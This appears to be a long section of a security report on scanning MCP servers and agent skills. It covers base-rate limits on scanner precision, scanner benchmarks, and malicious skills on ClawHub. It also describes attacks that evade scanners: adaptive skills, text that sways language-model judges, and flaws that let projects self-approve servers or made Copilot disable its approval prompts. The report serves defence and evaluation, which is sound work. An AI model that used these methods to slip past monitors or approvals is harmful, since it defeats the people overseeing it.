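Li and Gao's count can show what happens when a scanner looks for something rare. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries, but analyzed servers from only four and extracted tools from 31,058. Some of the others had been deleted, were duplicates, had no tools, or had code that the program could not process. If all 18 suspicious servers were malicious and no others were, the base rate would be 18 in 31,058, or about 1 in 1,700.

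Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged server is malicious:

P(malicious | flag) = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose the scanner performs like Shaikh and Montaruli's three simple checks, with a recall of 44.4 percent and a false-positive rate of 7.2 percent. It would produce about 8 correct flags (18 × 0.444) and about 2,235 false ones (31,040 × 0.072), so roughly 1 flag in 280 would be correct.

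Using all 67,057 servers as the total would give about 1 in 600, but it would also count about 36,000 servers as harmless even though the analysis has no result for them.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the figure of 18 comes from a scanner. The true number could be higher, because the scanner searched for particular phrases and must have missed some malicious wording, or lower, because most of what it found was demonstrations. If the true number were 180, about 1 flag in 29 would be right. For half the flags to be right at these error rates, about 14 percent of all servers would have to be malicious.

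The example also assumes that each server has only one tool description. If the servers instead had 12 tools each, as in the case described earlier, the same checks would reject 59 percent of harmless servers and 76 percent of malicious ones, and about 1 in 1,350 rejected servers would be malicious.

A hand check in *MalTool* (2026) is consistent with precision this low. Two of its authors inspected 200 randomly chosen real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour. But if 1 flag in 280 were correct, a sample of 200 would contain no malicious tool about half the time, so the check doesn't show whether precision is very low or zero.

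People often overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. In the paper's medical example, 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people are so much more numerous that their false positives far outnumber the true ones.

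To analyze the detection of computer break-ins, Axelsson assumed a small office whose computers record a million events a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. If a detector catches every attack event and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are right. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be.

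The same is true of the registry example. Raising recall from 44.4 percent to 100 percent would improve the odds that a flag is right from 1 in 280 to only 1 in 125. The false-positive rate has much more room to improve. At the same recall, half the flags would be right if that rate fell from 7.2 percent to about 0.026 percent, or 1 in 3,900 harmless servers.

A low base rate has the opposite effect on passes, making the scanner look better than it is. In the example, 99.97 percent of the servers that pass are harmless, but 99.94 percent of all servers were harmless before the scan. A registry could truthfully advertise the 99.97 percent figure even though its scanner missed 10 of the 18 malicious servers.

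### Reading the flagged servers first

Defenders of scanning can reply that even flags with low precision may be useful for deciding which servers a person reads first. In the example, a reviewer would need to read about 1,700 servers chosen at random to find one malicious server, but only about 280 flagged servers, roughly a sixth as many.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the reviews take. At ten minutes each, one person would need about nine working weeks to read all 2,243 flagged servers and would find 8 of the 18. A registry could spread the work by reviewing new versions as they arrive. The official registry received about 220 a day in the period Kraishan studied. A scanner that flagged 7.2 percent of them would send reviewers about 16 a day, and one that flagged 59 percent, as in the calculation for servers with 12 tools, would send about 130.

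Kraishan recommends handling each type of flag according to its measured precision. A developer's automated checks could reject code for a missing version number or a forwarded credential, because those flags are usually right. Flags for command injection should first go to a program that traces where the text comes from, and reach a person only if it confirms them.

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro tried a similar process on more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. Their first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second, critical pass kept just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model then checked a random 2,287 of these and kept 438. The researchers read all 438 and confirmed 93. The last agent raised the confirmed share from about 4 percent to 21 percent and left people with a fifth as many reports to read.

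Nobody read the 1,849 reports that this agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser allow that it may have kept only 60 percent of the real vulnerabilities, in which case it discarded about 62 of them. They also apply the 4 percent to all 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, but the 4 percent is a share of reported vulnerabilities, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities, probably in fewer than 610 repositories, since one repository can have several.

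Reviewers working through a queue also have to keep paying attention. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to investigate each one. Axelsson notes that people in security had long known that the best time to get past an electronic alarm system was during the day, when staff used to false alarms were more likely to be lax. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless servers in a row may not read the next one carefully.

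The flags must also be better than chance, and Cisco's rules were not in the tests by King and colleagues. When scanners flag 96.89 percent of servers, as in MCPZoo, the flags barely reduce the number of servers to review, so reviewers also need a severity score or some other way to rank them.

An informed attacker can make the review order misleading. If all 18 malicious publishers had tested their descriptions against the scanner and passed, the queue would contain 2,235 harmless servers, and the 18 would be among the servers that reviewers had postponed. A registry can limit this by also reviewing a random sample of the servers that passed. At a base rate of 1 in 1,700, a sample of 500 would probably contain none of the 18, but if the scanner were missing a common problem, the sample would have a good chance of revealing it.

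## Marketplace scanners for agent skills and authors who can test against them

Malicious servers seem to be rare in the MCP registries, but malicious skills were common on at least one marketplace in early 2026. ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which found 341 malicious ones (12 percent), 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools, and told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and wallets. By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

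### Scanning on ClawHub and skills.sh

VirusTotal (2026) reported on 2 February that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, and OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal would scan everything on ClawHub. The service compares each new skill with known malware, and a language model reviews the skill's instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model finds benign, adds warnings to those it finds suspicious, and blocks downloads of those it finds malicious. The scan runs again every day. OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". ClawHub also added ClawScan, its own language-model review.

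Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that these checks had not blocked. Two posed as trading assistants and used the same kind of false installation step as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. The third delivered the same password stealer as the February campaign. JFrog, another security company, had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Its VirusTotal result was clean.

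The other two skills made money for their publishers without installing malware. One recommended banks and brokers through links that earned its publisher a commission, like the kitchen-scale tool described earlier. The other pooled money from many users' agents in a cryptocurrency scheme that favoured its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. The scanners missed at least these five skills and may have missed others, so the count doesn't give a miss rate.

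On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills with SkillSpector, a scanner that combines rules with a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* found that the marketplace's scanners rarely agreed. VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of pattern rules all flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one of the three. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. ClawScan used the scanners' results to choose its label, so this difference doesn't show that VirusTotal is the better detector.

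Later that month, Trail of Bits published *The sorry state of skill distribution*, an audit of the scanners on ClawHub, Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner, and the three scanners on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the software company Vercel. The auditors wrote four malicious skills and got past every scanner they tried, taking under an hour for three of the four. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute needed months of research to defeat two companies' hosted filters. The auditors could read Cisco's code and run its scanner privately, which gave them the advantages that the theory of adaptive attack predicts.

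Trail of Bits proposed changes to Cisco's scanner, including a strict mode that rejects files the scanner cannot inspect and code analysis for two more programming languages. It warned that neither of these would stop malicious instructions written in ordinary text. It also approved of ClawHub's rule that a skill may contain only certain types of file, which removes many hiding places with little inconvenience to honest publishers.

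Their main advice was to rely on the source of a skill instead of a scan. An organisation can keep its own collection of skills, pin the version of each one and control who may add or update them. Unit 42 similarly recommends checking the publisher and reading every line. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a further step, still only a proposal in June, in which ClawHub would sign the skills it had reviewed.

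More scanning has since produced many warnings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* collected SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that the scanner advised against installing 45.8 percent of them. If 0.3 percent of skills were malicious, the share that ClawScan found in May, and SkillSpector warned about every one, only about 1 in 150 of its warnings would concern a malicious skill. By contrast, the marketplace SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, runs no scanner.

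### Seven scanners on the same skills

To compare scanners, researchers need a large collection of skills whose labels they trust. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled one with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated 3,214 more. They kept a generated skill only if a coding agent using it in an isolated environment carried out the intended attack.

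Adversa AI, a security company, ran seven open-source scanners on 3,797 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills from this collection. It counted a skill as flagged if the scanner reported at least one sign of an attack and rated that sign high or critical. The table gives the results for Cisco's scanner, NVIDIA's scanner and the noisiest one, huifer's skill-security-scan. The first row is an imaginary scanner that flags everything, and the last column is a calculation explained below.

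| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | F1 in this test | F1 if 1% of skills were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.655 | 0.020 |
| skill-security-scan | 63.1% | 62.4% | 0.551 | 0.020 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 43.8% | 20.9% | 0.528 | 0.040 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 33.0% | 8.6% | 0.464 | 0.067 |

F1 combines precision and recall in a single score between 0 and 1:

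F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Adversa points out that none of the seven scanners beat the F1 of flagging everything, but this is mostly a result of the mix of skills. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of malicious skills, which was 48.7 percent here. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.487 / 1.487, or 0.655, even though it doesn't separate malicious skills from harmless ones. F1 doesn't count the harmless skills a scanner correctly passes, so a scanner gains little by avoiding false alarms when only about half the skills are harmless.

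The last column shows what each scanner would score if 1 percent of skills were malicious and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. Flagging everything would then score 0.020, and the order of the three real scanners reverses. Cisco's scanner was 3.8 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one, and NVIDIA's was 2.1 times as likely. For skill-security-scan the ratio was 1.01, so its flags were almost useless at any base rate.

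Adversa's test has several faults. The company makes a competing scanner, although it left that scanner out of the comparison. Adversa turned off the stages that use a language model, so the figures cover only the rules and other fixed analysis. It also found that 493 of the malicious entries were empty folders, which no scanner could be expected to flag. If no scanner flagged them, recall on the remaining 3,304 was about 38 percent for Cisco, 50 percent for NVIDIA and 73 percent for skill-security-scan.

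A marketplace metadata file also leaked the labels. It was present in 3,878 of the 4,000 harmless skills and none of the malicious ones, so a scanner could partly infer which skills were malicious by checking for the file. Adversa discovered this afterward and did not rerun the test.

Guo and colleagues' results support the figure for Cisco's scanner. With its language model off, the scanner had a recall of 35.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 9.6 percent. Results for the noisiest scanner vary much more between studies. Guo and colleagues report that Skill Security Scan, apparently the same program, flagged only 8.7 percent of malicious skills and 21 percent of harmless ones. Such a large difference probably comes from how each team turned the tool's warnings into a verdict.

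A scanner that ranks high on one collection can also do poorly on another. Hackmyagent leads a public ranking based on a different collection, where it flagged 1.2 percent of harmless items. In Adversa's test, a slightly newer version flagged 43.8 percent of harmless skills and 42.1 percent of malicious ones. Adversa explains that the harmless items in the other collection are mostly short configuration files, while real skills are long documents that mention passwords, web addresses and sending data because their work involves them.

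### Turning the language model on

Guo and colleagues also tested scanners with their language models turned on, using the full collection.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
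| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |

The model raised Cisco's recall from about a third to more than 90 percent, so Adversa's figures greatly understate what the complete product can catch. It also nearly quadrupled the false alarms. If 1 percent of skills were malicious, about 1 in 40 flags would be correct with the model, compared with about 1 in 28 without it.

VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent of the 703 skills that real attackers had published, despite its poor results in this table. Most of those skills came from a few campaigns that delivered known malware, and two accounts had published 81 percent of them. VirusTotal is therefore useful against attackers who reuse old malware, but much less useful against those who change methods. The 87.9 percent also partly reflects repetition, since only 193 of the 703 skills remained after *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill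 Hubs* removed duplicates. A manual review confirmed 148 of those 193 as malicious.

That study tested six scanners with three language models on seven sets of skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of written instructions that a coding agent follows to review a skill. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0 percent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with the same model missed 4.9 percent and flagged 17.8 percent. On one set, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, so a scanner's score means little unless the model is named.

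Scanners often found the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill, or a later stage dismissed the finding. False alarms often arose because a scanner flagged a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill's task required it. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, and its average F1 rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

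What a scanner checks for can matter more than which model it uses. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that let an agent act without a person's approval. Adding GPT-5.4 raised the share of these that Cisco's scanner caught from 2 to 15 percent, and SkillSpector's share from 21 to 46 percent. In most configurations, between 23 and 29 percent of the scanners' flags were on instructions that instead required more approval, so a publisher may get a warning for adding a safeguard.

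### Adding evidence from a trial run

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested whether running a skill would reduce false alarms. They collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills, developed their system on 560 of them, and kept the other 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones for the final test.

Their system has three layers:

1. Pattern rules search the skill's files and rate each match as low, medium or high.
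2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill for up to five minutes in an isolated environment. It performs only safe actions, and records any dangerous instruction that it declines to follow. The researchers also log files, programs and network traffic.
3. A group of language-model agents reads the evidence, compares it with the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict.

The researchers then gave the third layer different amounts of evidence and compared the results with existing scanners on the same 140 skills.

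| System | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents, skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| With pattern-rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| With the trial run | 63 | 5 |
| With both | 68 | 5 |
| Cisco, default settings | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco, with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| General YARA rules | 73 | 49 |

The trial run helped most. Pattern-rule matches alone made the agents so cautious about labeling a skill malicious that they missed 52 of the 80 malicious skills. Adding the same matches to the trial run helped the agents catch five more malicious skills without any new false alarms.

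Cisco's default recall was 91 percent in Truong-Le and colleagues' test and 33 percent in Adversa's, although neither test used a language model. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a flag, while Adversa required a high or critical one. The false-positive rate was 55 percent under the looser rule and 8.6 percent under the stricter one. The two tests used different skills, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but it shows why reports of a scanner's recall should include its false-positive rate.

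The comparison favours the new system in some ways. Its main agents used a language model with 122 billion parameters, while the model in Cisco's scanner had 8 billion. With only 60 harmless skills, five false alarms are consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent. One collection also supplied half of the malicious skills and no harmless ones, and another supplied two thirds of the harmless skills and no malicious ones. A system developed on these collections could benefit from differences in style unrelated to malice.

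The researchers say they did not test attackers who adapt to the system. Watching what skills do may be more reliable than reading their text. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that SkillDetonate, another system that runs skills, caught 87 percent of real malicious ones, and that its detection rate stayed steady when researchers disguised them.

### Attacks written for one scanner

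Adversa did run an adaptive test on its own scanner. The scanner had missed only three attacks in a fixed set. The company then had AI agents write new attacks against it, and used a check independent of the scanner's rules to confirm that each skill still contained a working attack. The scanner caught 13 of 191, or 6.8 percent.

After a round of fixes, the scanner caught 92 of 191 attacks (48.2 percent), which suggests that Adversa reran the same attacks. If so, this result shows that the fixes worked on known attacks, but not how the repaired scanner would do against an author who had studied it.

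The company traced the misses to six causes, two of which it had introduced while trying to reduce false alarms. An exception that lets legitimate skills through can also let malicious ones through, and a test on old attacks may never trigger it. A vendor that reports fewer false alarms after an update should therefore also repeat its adaptive test.

Combining scanners helped only a little. On 163 of the adaptive attacks, the best single scanner caught 50.9 percent. Flagging a skill whenever any of three scanners flagged it raised this to 62.0 percent, but also combined their false alarms. The combination with the fewest false alarms caught 1.2 percent of the attacks.

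Adversa also tried to replace hand-written rules with a classifier that learned from the words in MalSkillBench. It reached an F1 of 0.951 on unseen skills from the same collection. On a different collection, it flagged 3,748 of 3,975 harmless items, or 94 percent. It did worse after training on two collections, when the typical harmless item scored as more malicious than the typical malicious one. The company concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise a style of document. Many of the malicious skills came from one generator and shared its vocabulary.

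*MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate project despite the similar name, found the same weakness. Its best word-based classifier flagged 9.4 percent of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources. When the test skills came from new sources, it flagged 62.4 percent of harmless skills and still caught 95.6 percent of malicious ones. On those new sources, Cisco's scanner without a language model flagged 1.1 percent of harmless skills but caught only 2.5 percent of malicious ones, and SkillSpector's rules caught none. The tests gave every detector only the main instruction file, which put scanners that also analyse scripts at a disadvantage.

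### An honest skill that looks like an attack

Anthropic publishes skills that let an agent work with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each contains a helper script that starts LibreOffice, a free office program. Some isolated environments block a type of local connection that LibreOffice uses, so the script makes LibreOffice load a small piece of code that works around the block. If that code isn't already there, the script builds it.

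Trail of Bits could hardly imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. Code loaded this way can do whatever LibreOffice can, including read the user's documents. Yet the script has an ordinary purpose, and the skill would fail in some environments without it. When the auditors ran Cisco's scanner on the skill, a pattern rule rated the problem medium. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated it low based on the skill's explanation.

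A dishonest publisher could copy the skill, including the explanation, and change the extra code so that it also sends each document to the publisher. A scanner that checks how the code loads but does not analyse what it does would give the original and the copy the same ratings, so no threshold could separate them. Cisco's scanner normally blocks a skill only for a high or critical finding, so it would pass both. If a marketplace lowered the threshold to medium, it would block both, and its users could no longer edit office documents with Anthropic's skills.

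A better scanner might catch this attack by reading the extra code and noticing that the copy sends documents away. But it would still have difficulty distinguishing such a copy from an honest skill that sends documents to an archive, as in the bakery example. The scanner can't safely rely on the explanation, because the dishonest publisher can copy it and a language-model judge may be swayed by the text it reads. If the scanner ignores explanations altogether, the honest skill looks more suspicious.

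The overlap extends beyond this one script. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner gave a median of one alert to both harmless and malicious skills. The YARA rules gave a median of 55 alerts to harmless skills and 54.5 to malicious ones. Harmless skills averaged more YARA alerts, 106 compared with 60, so raising the alert threshold would often have excluded malicious skills before harmless ones.

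Their own system made a similar mistake with a skill for looking up research. The skill used its vendor's documented installation command and sent an access key to the service that needed it. The trial run scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and one finding described the installation command as benign. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100.

A reviewer could settle both cases by checking who published the skill, whether the environment needs the workaround, and whether the key goes to the right company. The maintainer of a curated collection can do this and approve the checked version by name, but it takes longer than a scan and someone has to repeat it whenever the skill changes.

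## Attackers who can change the scanner's rules, exceptions or approvals

A careful reviewer's approval of a skill protects users only if nobody else can alter the record of that approval. Scanner evaluations usually omit this problem. *SkillMutator* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on skill scanners, assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the skill but has not compromised the scanner, the agent's software or the operating system. This assumption lets the benchmark measure how well a scanner analyzes skills, but the results apply only where the assumption is true.

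### Five things an attacker might change

Anyone who relies on a scanner should ask who can write to its program, rules, exception list and approval record, and to the channel that carries its verdict. The table shows what a clean result means if an attacker controls one of these.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What a clean result then means |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Replace the scanner's code | Nothing, because the code can report whatever the attacker chooses |
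| Rules | Delete or weaken a rule | The tool triggered none of the rules that remain |
| Exceptions | Mark a finding as acceptable | The scanner found nothing, or hid what it found |
| Approvals | Add an approval, or change what an old one covers | An approval exists, but perhaps nobody approved this tool |
| Verdict channel | Alter the report on its way to the user | The scanner may have found a problem that the user never heard about |

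Suppose a rule flags the kitchen-scale tool because its description contains an instruction to recommend a brand. An attacker who deletes the rule also removes its alerts for other tools, and someone may notice. If the attacker instead adds an exception for this one description, every other result stays the same.

An attacker may be able to change both a scanner's rules and its exceptions through a single file. According to Cisco's *Scan Policy Guide*, one policy file for the company's Skill Scanner can disable rules, lower the severity of findings, add trusted download sites and switch off whole stages of the analysis. Anyone who can edit that file can make these changes without modifying the program.

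### Approvals in Cursor and Claude Code

A software project can include a configuration file that tells Cursor, a coding agent, which command to run to start an MCP server. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor did not ask again if someone later changed the command, because it tied the approval to the server's name (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-54136*). A colleague with access to a shared project could therefore get approval for a harmless command and later replace it with a malicious one.

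MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), appeared on 1 August and covers Cursor versions 1.2.4 and below. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or the ability to write files on the user's computer. The US cybersecurity agency's assessment, added on 4 August, listed no known exploitation.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3, which fixed it, on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval after any change to the configuration, even an added space. This stops an attacker who can edit only the project. An attacker who can write anywhere on the user's computer might be able to edit the stored approvals. Frequent requests about trivial changes could teach users to approve changes without reading them.

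Even a completely accurate scan of the original command would not have helped, because the attacker changed the command afterwards. Attackers can also change tool definitions after a scan, and the usual defence is pinning.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a project's settings file could approve the project's own MCP servers. The servers' commands ran before the user could read the warning. Check Point reported this on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by requiring the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

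The feature was meant to give everyone on a team the same tools without manual setup, but it also let the publisher of an untrusted project answer on the user's behalf. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers tend to see configuration files as harmless data and rarely review them as carefully as code.

Sometimes an agent can change its own approval settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a flaw, fixed in August 2025, that let attackers use malicious text to make Microsoft's coding agent turn off its approval requests.

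### The compromise of Trivy

Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security, looks for problems such as known software vulnerabilities. It does not scan tool descriptions, but its compromise in March 2026 is relevant here because many organisations run it automatically, with access to their passwords and keys, whenever they build software.

The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), reports that on 19 March an attacker with stolen credentials published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4, and redirected version tags for two add-ons that install and run Trivy in automated builds. A version tag is a label that points to a particular copy of the code, and someone with enough access can point it to another.

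| Component | What the attacker changed | Approximate exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Published a malicious release | 3 hours |
| Add-on that runs Trivy | Redirected 76 of 77 version tags | 12 hours |
| Add-on that installs Trivy | Redirected all 7 version tags | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | Published malicious images on 22 March | 10 hours |

An early notice on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list had counted 75 altered tags out of 76 for the add-on that runs Trivy.

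The attack began weeks earlier, in late February, when attackers obtained an access token through a misconfiguration, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones remained valid. As of 1 April, Aqua had found no indication that the attack had affected its commercial products.

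The malicious code in the add-ons stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected, which may have been entirely correct. Neither account describes falsified scan results, but an attacker who can insert code before the scan could also alter the results.

GitHub's *Skill-scanner Unsecured Network Binding Vulnerability* (2026) reports that outsiders could upload files to arbitrary folders on a computer running Cisco's AI tool scanner, Skill Scanner, if the user had turned on its optional server. Depending on the program's permissions, those folders might have included the ones that held the scanner's rules. Cisco fixed the flaw in version 1.0.2, and the advisory mentions no attacks.

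### Text that influences its own judge

A publisher who cannot write to any of the five things may still influence a language-model judge. The publisher's text cannot change a pattern rule, but a judge model receives that text in the same input as its instructions and may respond to it instead of only evaluating it. If it does, the publisher affects how the judge applies its standard, including to other parts of the same skill.

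The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists an experiment in which attacks on language-model judges succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time, with the highest rate on a small open model. The judges were doing tasks such as comparing answers and reviewing code, so this figure is not an estimate for scanners of tool descriptions. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that resistance to such attacks varied substantially with the judge's prompt template, so a scanner's makers need to test the prompt they use.

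The danger is greater when a language model can dismiss findings from the scanner's rules. In NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an optional language model removes any of these findings that it classifies as false alarms. NVIDIA says the model's prompt includes protections against manipulation.

In the invented registry from the beginning, the scanner flagged 16 of 20 malicious tools and 49 harmless ones. Suppose a language model reviews these 65 flags and correctly dismisses 40 of the false alarms. Precision rises from 25 to 64 percent. But if the malicious publishers' text also leads the model to dismiss 12 correct flags, only 4 malicious tools remain flagged, and recall falls from 80 to 20 percent.

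One defence is to choose a set of findings that no model can overrule. Suppose that 10 of the 16 correct flags and 5 of the 49 false alarms come from such protected rules. At least half of the 20 malicious tools then remain flagged, whatever their descriptions contain, but a person must handle the five false alarms. The best rules to protect are those that are rarely wrong, such as one that flags a calculator that requests login keys.

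This protects findings from the model, but publishers can still reword their text so that it never matches the protected rules. The model can still help with those cases if it is allowed to add findings.

A fixed program can also make the final decision. skills.sh's *Safe Skill Install* describes a skill that runs Cisco's scanner through a script, which sorts the result into safe, caution, unsafe or failed. An agent explains the result to the user but does not choose it. According to the documentation, malicious text in a skill cannot influence the decision because the script never processes that text.

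That is true of the script itself, but if its findings come from a language-model judge, the skill's text may already have influenced them. The verdict also passes through the agent, which reads the report and carries out the installation. If the agent misreports "unsafe" as "safe", the user may approve a skill that the script correctly rejected. The software that installs skills should therefore read the script's result directly and refuse anything marked unsafe or failed.

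### Signed and pinned releases

A digital signature lets users check who released a set of rules and whether anyone has changed it since. Signatures and pinning, which the Trivy attack tested on a scanner's program, can also protect the scanner's rules.

Pinning protected users when it covered every component. Users who identified Trivy's images by hash were safe, while those who relied on the tag for the latest version could receive a malicious one. Some users had pinned a pre-9 April 2025 copy of the add-on that runs Trivy. That copy was safe, but it fetched a second add-on by version tag, so these users could still receive malicious code. A scanner's pin needs to cover its rules and the components it downloads, as well as the main program.

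Signatures were less conclusive, because a signature can show that a file came from the project's release system but not that whoever started the release had permission. The attacker produced version 0.69.4 through Trivy's own release system, and the advisory's list of malicious files includes a signature for it. The maintainers therefore showed users how to check the date as well, since a version signed on 1 March was older than the attack. A check for the release system's signature should have rejected the two images of 22 March, because the attacker uploaded them directly to Docker Hub.

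The evidence about locked releases is mixed. GitHub, which hosts the code, offers "immutable" releases, which are supposed to be unchangeable. The maintainers credit this feature with protecting the one tag that the attacker left alone. Aqua Security says the attacker may instead have left it alone because it already pointed to the copy of the code on which the malicious versions were based. The company also found "Immutable" badges beside the altered tags, and suggests that the attacker may have deliberately locked them after changing them. It recommends pinning by hash.

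Pinning also prevents a scanner from catching a new attack until someone approves the updated rules, which attackers can read in the meantime. Aqua Security deliberately keeps its commercial version behind the open-source one and reviews changes before adopting them, so the malicious release never reached the commercial version. Even a one-day wait would have avoided version 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours. But waiting would not have protected users of the add-ons, because the attacker redirected the tags of old versions they already used.

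### Where to keep rules and exceptions

Cisco's *Scan Policies* advises organisations to store their policy file in the project's repository, which records who changed the policy and when. But if the repository also contains the skills that the scanner checks, a contributor may be able to submit a malicious skill and a weaker policy together.

Some scanners deliberately let projects override central rules. In skillshare's *Audit Rules*, a project's rules apply on top of the user's global rules and can disable them. This is convenient for a project that teaches security, whose example attacks would otherwise trigger constant alerts. But it is unsafe if the scanner takes those rules from the untrusted project it is checking.

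It is safer to keep the rules where neither the agent nor the scanned project can change them, and to let projects add rules but not remove them. The security course would then have to ask a central reviewer for its exceptions. This arrangement would have prevented the kind of self-approval that Check Point found in Claude Code, but it would not stop an attacker who has the central maintainer's credentials, as the attacker did in the Trivy case.

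The folder for add-on scanners needs the same protection. DefenseClaw, Cisco's system for controlling what agents may load, runs any custom scanner it finds in a particular folder and treats the result like that of a built-in scanner, according to Cisco's *Add a custom scanner*. The documentation's example puts this folder in the user's home directory, where an agent running under the user's account may be able to write.

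Exceptions need review even when they look minor. Cisco discourages disabling rules, which it says leaves "zero visibility", and recommends lowering a noisy rule's severity instead, so that its findings stay in the report. But if only high or critical findings block a skill, and nobody reads the reports of skills that pass, lowering a rule from high to low has the same effect as disabling it.

A scanner's built-in exceptions can matter as much as those an attacker adds. Cisco's scanner normally gives a high rating to a command that downloads and runs an installer, but a low one if the installer comes from a trusted site. The strict policy lists no trusted sites, the default lists 17, and the permissive policy lists 27. The permissive policy also disables eight rules.

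NVIDIA's *Scanning Agent Skills* recommends blocking a release with a critical or high finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. An acceptance is easier to check if it names the rule, the exact version of the skill, the reviewer and the reason. SkillSpector can now hide accepted findings from later scans. According to Socket, users can select them one at a time by fingerprint or in groups by pattern. A pattern saves work, but it can hide a new problem that nobody has reviewed.

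A reviewer can approve a bad exception in good faith, just as Adversa AI weakened its own scanner while trying to reduce false alarms.

### What a verdict should record

A "no findings" result is easier to check if it comes with a record of which rules the scanner used and what it read. Cisco's Skill Scanner can attach a fingerprint of the policy to its results. If the fingerprint doesn't match the policy an organisation approved, someone has changed the settings. The scanner also records when it leaves a file out of the language model's review because the file is too long.

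The option to attach the fingerprint is in the policy file, so an attacker who can weaken the policy can also turn off the fingerprint. The software that receives the verdict should reject it if the fingerprint is missing or wrong, and should get the expected value from somewhere the attacker cannot modify.

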